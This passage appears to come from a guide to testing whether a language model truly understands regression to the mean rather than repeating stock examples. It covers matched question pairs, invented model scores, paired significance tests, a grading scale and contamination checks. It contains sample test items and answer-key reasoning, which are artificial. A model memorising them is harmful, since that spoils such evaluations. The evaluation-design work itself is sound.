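The evaluator can also reverse the question: "A pupil scored 130 on the second test. What do you predict she scored on the first?" The answer is 118 again, because the correlation is the same in both directions. Someone who thinks scores drift towards the average over time will expect a first score above 130, and someone who runs the formula backwards will get 100 + 30 ÷ 0.6 = 150. Galton's data had the same two-way pattern. As Shiffrin and colleagues explain, on average tall parents had children shorter than themselves, and tall adults had parents shorter than themselves.

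Another question changes the pupil's comparison group. Suppose the pupil with 130 on the first test attends a selective school whose pupils average 140 on both tests, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.6 within the school. The prediction is now 140 + 0.6 × (130 − 140) = 134, so her score should rise. Kellen and Spektor similarly note that whether we expect a male student to gain or lose weight depends on whether we compare him with all students or only with men. A model that always predicts a fall after a high score will get this question wrong.

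### Judging a speed camera

To test whether the model can use the concept, the evaluator can describe a council that installs a speed camera at a bend after a year with 14 collisions. Similar bends average 6 collisions a year. The correlation between one year's count and the next is 0.5, and the counts have the same spread in both years. The bend has 8 collisions in the camera's first year. The evaluator then asks how many collisions the camera prevented.

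Without the camera, the best prediction was 6 + 0.5 × (14 − 6) = 10. Collisions fell by 6, and regression accounts for 4 of those. The other 2 may be due to the camera or to chance, because a count that averages 10 is often 3 higher or lower. A good answer should give the prediction of 10, explain that data from one bend can't show whether the camera reduced collisions, and ask for figures from similar bends without cameras.

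The answer "It was only regression" is also wrong. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied 62 cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres of the cameras fell by 34 per cent. The researchers attributed 11 percentage points of this to the cameras, an effect they couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. National trends accounted for about 5 points, which leaves about 18 for regression. But accidents causing any injury fell by 26 per cent, and the researchers attributed 25 points of that to the cameras after allowing for trends and regression. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, judged that cameras at more than 4,000 sites saved around 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004, even after allowing for regression.

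Cameras are a familiar example, so the evaluator should add a less familiar detail. She could say that the council chose the site in January but didn't switch on the camera until October, and ask what would happen to collisions in between. They should fall to about 10 a year straight away, because the bad luck that led the council to choose the bend is unlikely to continue. Earlier research found appreciably lower collision rates during this wait, according to a comment on Understanding Uncertainty's *Speed cameras, regression-to-the-mean, and the Daily Mail (again)* by someone who wrote a report on cameras.

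She should also check whether the model mentions regression to the mean without being prompted. According to Transport Scotland, its annual bulletins on more than 400 camera sites had compared accidents before and after installation without allowing for regression or national trends. Yet councils often choose sites because of recent accidents. The British guidelines listed in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* call for at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in the previous three years. The evaluator could write a short bulletin with the same flaw as Transport Scotland's and ask the model only for comments.

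### Auctions and springs

An associative probe needs a connection that has a checkable consequence. Regression to the mean has such a connection with the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to pay too much. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of Atlantic Richfield, an oil company that usually found less oil than it expected when it won drilling rights. Several firms estimate how much oil there is, and the winner is likely to have overestimated it. In the same way, the pupil with the top score is likely to have had good luck.

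Since this connection is already in print, the model should get no credit for merely stating it. The evaluator can ask what happens to the average overpayment if the number of firms rises from 3 to 30, assuming that each firm bids its own unbiased estimate. The overpayment increases. If the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of £10 million, the highest of 3 is too high by about £8.5 million on average, and the highest of 30 by about £20 million. She can then ask what happens if the government picks a firm by lottery and charges it its own estimate. The average overpayment is zero, because a high estimate no longer makes a firm more likely to get the rights. The model should also say where the comparison fails. For example, firms can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates, but a pupil can't remove luck from a test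 score in advance.

To test whether the model accepts a tempting false link, the evaluator can ask it to judge this claim: "Extreme scores return towards the average because something pulls them back, as a spring pulls back a weight." A good answer rejects the claim and gives a counterexample. After a six on a fair die, the next roll averages 3.5, though nothing connects the two rolls. A force that only pulled scores inwards would also make the second set less spread out than the first, and it wouldn't explain why extreme second scores tend to follow first scores closer to the average.

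A weight on a spring that gets random knocks can keep a steady spread and also show regression, so the marking key should accept it as an example. The key should mark as wrong any claim that regression requires a spring or anything like one.

### When there is no regression

A useful follow-up is "When would you expect no regression?" One correct answer is when the two tests correlate perfectly and have equal spreads, so a pupil who scored 130 should score 130 again. Another is when the evaluator selects pupils at random rather than for high or low scores, so she should expect no change in the group's average.

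Experts disagree about how general regression to the mean is, so the marking key must allow for more than one answer. Shiffrin and colleagues say that it occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, and Haaf and colleagues say much the same about predictions from a straight line. Kellen and Spektor object that with some distributions, extreme cases move further from the average. Both claims can be true. Unless the correlation is perfect, a straight-line prediction is always closer to the average, in standard deviations, than the score it is based on, but the actual average outcomes for each score don't have to fall on a straight line.

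The evaluator can then return to the heights example and raise the correlation to 0.8. Each extra inch in a parent now predicts 0.8 × 2.8 ÷ 2 = 1.12 inches in the child, so a parent 2 inches above average predicts a child 2.24 inches above. This is still regression in standard deviations, because a parent 1 standard deviation above average predicts a child only 0.8 above, but it is not regression in inches. A model that has learned to repeat "closer to the average" without accounting for units will struggle to explain this. The evaluator should challenge right and wrong answers in the same words, so that she doesn't mistake agreeableness for understanding.

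### Scoring forty matched pairs

For the main comparison, the evaluator writes 40 matched pairs, each with a familiar question and a novel one. Ten of the novel questions use a new setting, ten a reversed direction, ten a negative correlation, and ten a case to judge. Every pair has its own setting to keep the pairs independent.

In one familiar question, a pupil scores 130 on the first of two exams. In the matching question, two judges mark the same performance at a piano competition, and the first gives it 130. With the same averages, spreads and correlation as before, the predicted second mark is 118 in both cases. But the pianist performs only once, so a model can't rely on the usual explanation that performance returns to normal.

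The invented model gets 38 familiar questions right and 28 novel ones. The pairs divide as follows:

| | Novel right | Novel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar right** | 27 | 11 |
| **Familiar wrong** | 1 | 1 |

The exact paired test uses only the 12 pairs in which the model got one question right and the other wrong. If novelty made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely outcomes, 13 of which contain at most one head, so the probability is 13 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.003. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives a *p*-value of about 0.006.

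If the two kinds of question were equally hard for this model, a result this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand. A rough 95 per cent interval for the gap is 10 to 40 percentage points. The test could easily miss a smaller gap. For example, if only six pairs had differed, five in favour of the familiar question and one in favour of the novel one, *p* would be about 0.22.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Such checks take very little work compared with writing the questions. But a small *p*-value doesn't show why the model did worse on the novel questions.

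### Checking whether the novel questions are harder

The novel questions may be more difficult. Negative correlations make it easier to get a sign wrong, and a long story about typists takes more reading than a line about exams. A model that used the right principle every time but made more mistakes on hard questions could produce the same 38, 28 and *p*-value. To check for this, the evaluator needs to know how people do on the same pairs.

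Five statisticians average 39 on the familiar questions and 38 on the novel ones, which suggests that the questions are clear and the answer key is right. But the statisticians get nearly everything right, so one set could be harder than the other without their scores showing it.

Novices' scores can be more informative if the evaluator teaches them the rule without the stock examples. Both kinds of question are then new to them, so any gap in their scores should come mostly from a difference in difficulty. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten for each kind of pair, averaged over 30 people for the novices.

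| Kind of pair | Model, familiar | Model, novel | Novices, familiar | Novices, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New setting | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Reversed direction | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Negative correlation | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Case to judge | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total out of 40** | **38** | **28** | **31** | **29** |

The novices lose 2 points and the model loses 10, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the model's gap. The breakdown by kind is much less certain. Even on negative correlations, where the model did better on the familiar question in all five uneven pairs, the exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.06.

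Questions that are equally hard for people may differ in difficulty for a model. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the other skills a task requires. Here that means asking the model to calculate 100 − 0.5 × 30 without a story, and to say what a negative correlation means.

An evaluator can use a weak model to check how many questions can be answered from the talking points alone. Suppose an old, small model gets 14 familiar questions and 9 novel ones right. She then gives it a page with the definition, Galton's heights, the flight instructors and the usual warnings, and its scores rise to 32 and 11. The page helps a great deal with the familiar questions and hardly at all with the novel ones, as it should if the novel questions are good. If the page had raised the novel score to 25, those questions would have tested little beyond the talking points. She should run this check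 before testing the main model, so that she can replace weak questions without knowing how the change will affect its score.

She should also ask the main model each question five times in separate conversations and use the majority result, which reduces the effect of a single slip. The sample is still 40 pairs, because five answers to the same question are not independent. The repeated answers also help her tell slips from misconceptions. For example, a model that gives 115 all five times on the typing question is probably applying the wrong rule.

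### Grading explanations

Human graders need to score the open questions on a scale. Haaf and colleagues describe five levels of understanding statistical software, from using it as a "black box" to being able to write all the code from scratch. They think the highest level is often unnecessary, and the same is true for regression. But graders can't observe "conceptual understanding" directly, so the scale's levels need to describe what they can observe.

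In this test, each open exchange has three parts: a question, the same question with one fact changed, and a request to say when the answer wouldn't hold. The grader gives the whole exchange one of these levels:

| Level | What the answers contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | A wrong account, such as that praise makes cadets careless |
| 1 | A correct definition or stock example, but no correct prediction |
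| 2 | A correct first prediction, but a wrong one after the change |
| 3 | Correct predictions before and after the change, and a reason that fits both |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, and a correct condition under which the prediction would fail |

A model may skip a level. If it names a correct condition but gets the second prediction wrong, the grader should give it level 2 and note the exception.

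Two people should grade each exchange separately, without knowing whether a model or a person wrote the answers. The evaluator can mix in answers from the novices and statisticians, and put them all in the same plain format so that neat headings don't reveal the models. She then measures how often the graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

*kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

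With five levels, one common version of kappa sets chance agreement at one in five. If the graders agree on 84 per cent of the exchanges, kappa is (0.84 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.8.

Experts with detailed instructions can still disagree a lot. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of their papers reviewed twice, the average kappa was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76 per cent of the time. The graders in this test have an easier job, because most answers contain a number. But if their kappa were that low, the evaluator should rewrite the scale and have the exchanges graded again.

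### Whether the test measures understanding

The test has construct validity only if its scores reflect a grasp of regression. Bean and colleagues recommend first defining the ability, including what doesn't count as having it. Here the ability is predicting one measurement from another that is imperfectly correlated with it, explaining the prediction, and recognising when regression matters. Repeating a definition or naming Galton doesn't count as having this ability.

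The definition has several parts, so the evaluator should score each one separately. She should also choose questions that represent the whole range of the topic. In the review, 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain. Choosing questions about regression that way would produce a test mostly about exams and athletes, with few questions on negative correlations or unequal spreads.

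A stronger check is whether the scores predict a useful skill, such as finding errors in draft reports. The evaluator could give several models a set of drafts on medical treatments, school programmes and road schemes, half with a regression error and half without. If the test is valid, models that score higher on the novel questions should find more errors without rejecting more sound reports. If scores on the familiar questions predict this just as well, the novel questions have added little.

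She must also keep the questions out of training data. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some questions back and adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers exclude a file from training and helps evaluators check whether they did. The string doesn't protect against someone copying the questions without it. She could write 80 pairs, use 40 now and save the rest for the next version of the model. If a later model does much better on the used pairs than on the saved ones, she should suspect contamination.

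### Wording the verdict

A single score of 66 out of 80 would hide the gap between the familiar and novel questions, so the evaluator should report a profile. For the invented model, she might write:

"Without web access or other tools, this version answered 38 of 40 familiar questions about regression to the mean and 28 of 40 matched novel ones. Novices who had learned only the rule averaged 31 on the familiar questions and 29 on the novel ones, so difficulty probably explains little of the gap. The model did well in new settings (9 of 10) and when judging cases (8), but less well on reversed questions (6) and negative correlations (5). Most of its wrong answers were the ones the usual account suggests. It reached level 3 or higher in 7 of 12 open exchanges. We tested only straight-line relations between two measurements."

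These results suggest that the model partly understands the topic but relies somewhat on familiar cases. Not all of its answers were rote reproduction, since it got most of the novel questions right and the weak model with the page got only 11. But it isn't reliable enough to check a report with negatively correlated measures.

If the model had instead scored 38 and 37 and usually reached level 3 or 4, the evaluator could report that it used the principle well beyond the familiar cases and that she found no clear sign of reliance on talking points. She shouldn't claim that it has no weaknesses, because even a perfect score on 40 questions would only put the error rate below about 7 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule.

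Suppose the model had scored 38 and 28, but the novices had averaged 33 and 24. The model's *p*-value would still be 0.006 if its pairs divided in the same way, but the novices' gap would be almost as large as the model's. The evaluator could report that the model did worse on the novel questions, but not that it relied on rote reproduction. To find out whether it did, she would need new pairs in which novices do equally well on both questions.
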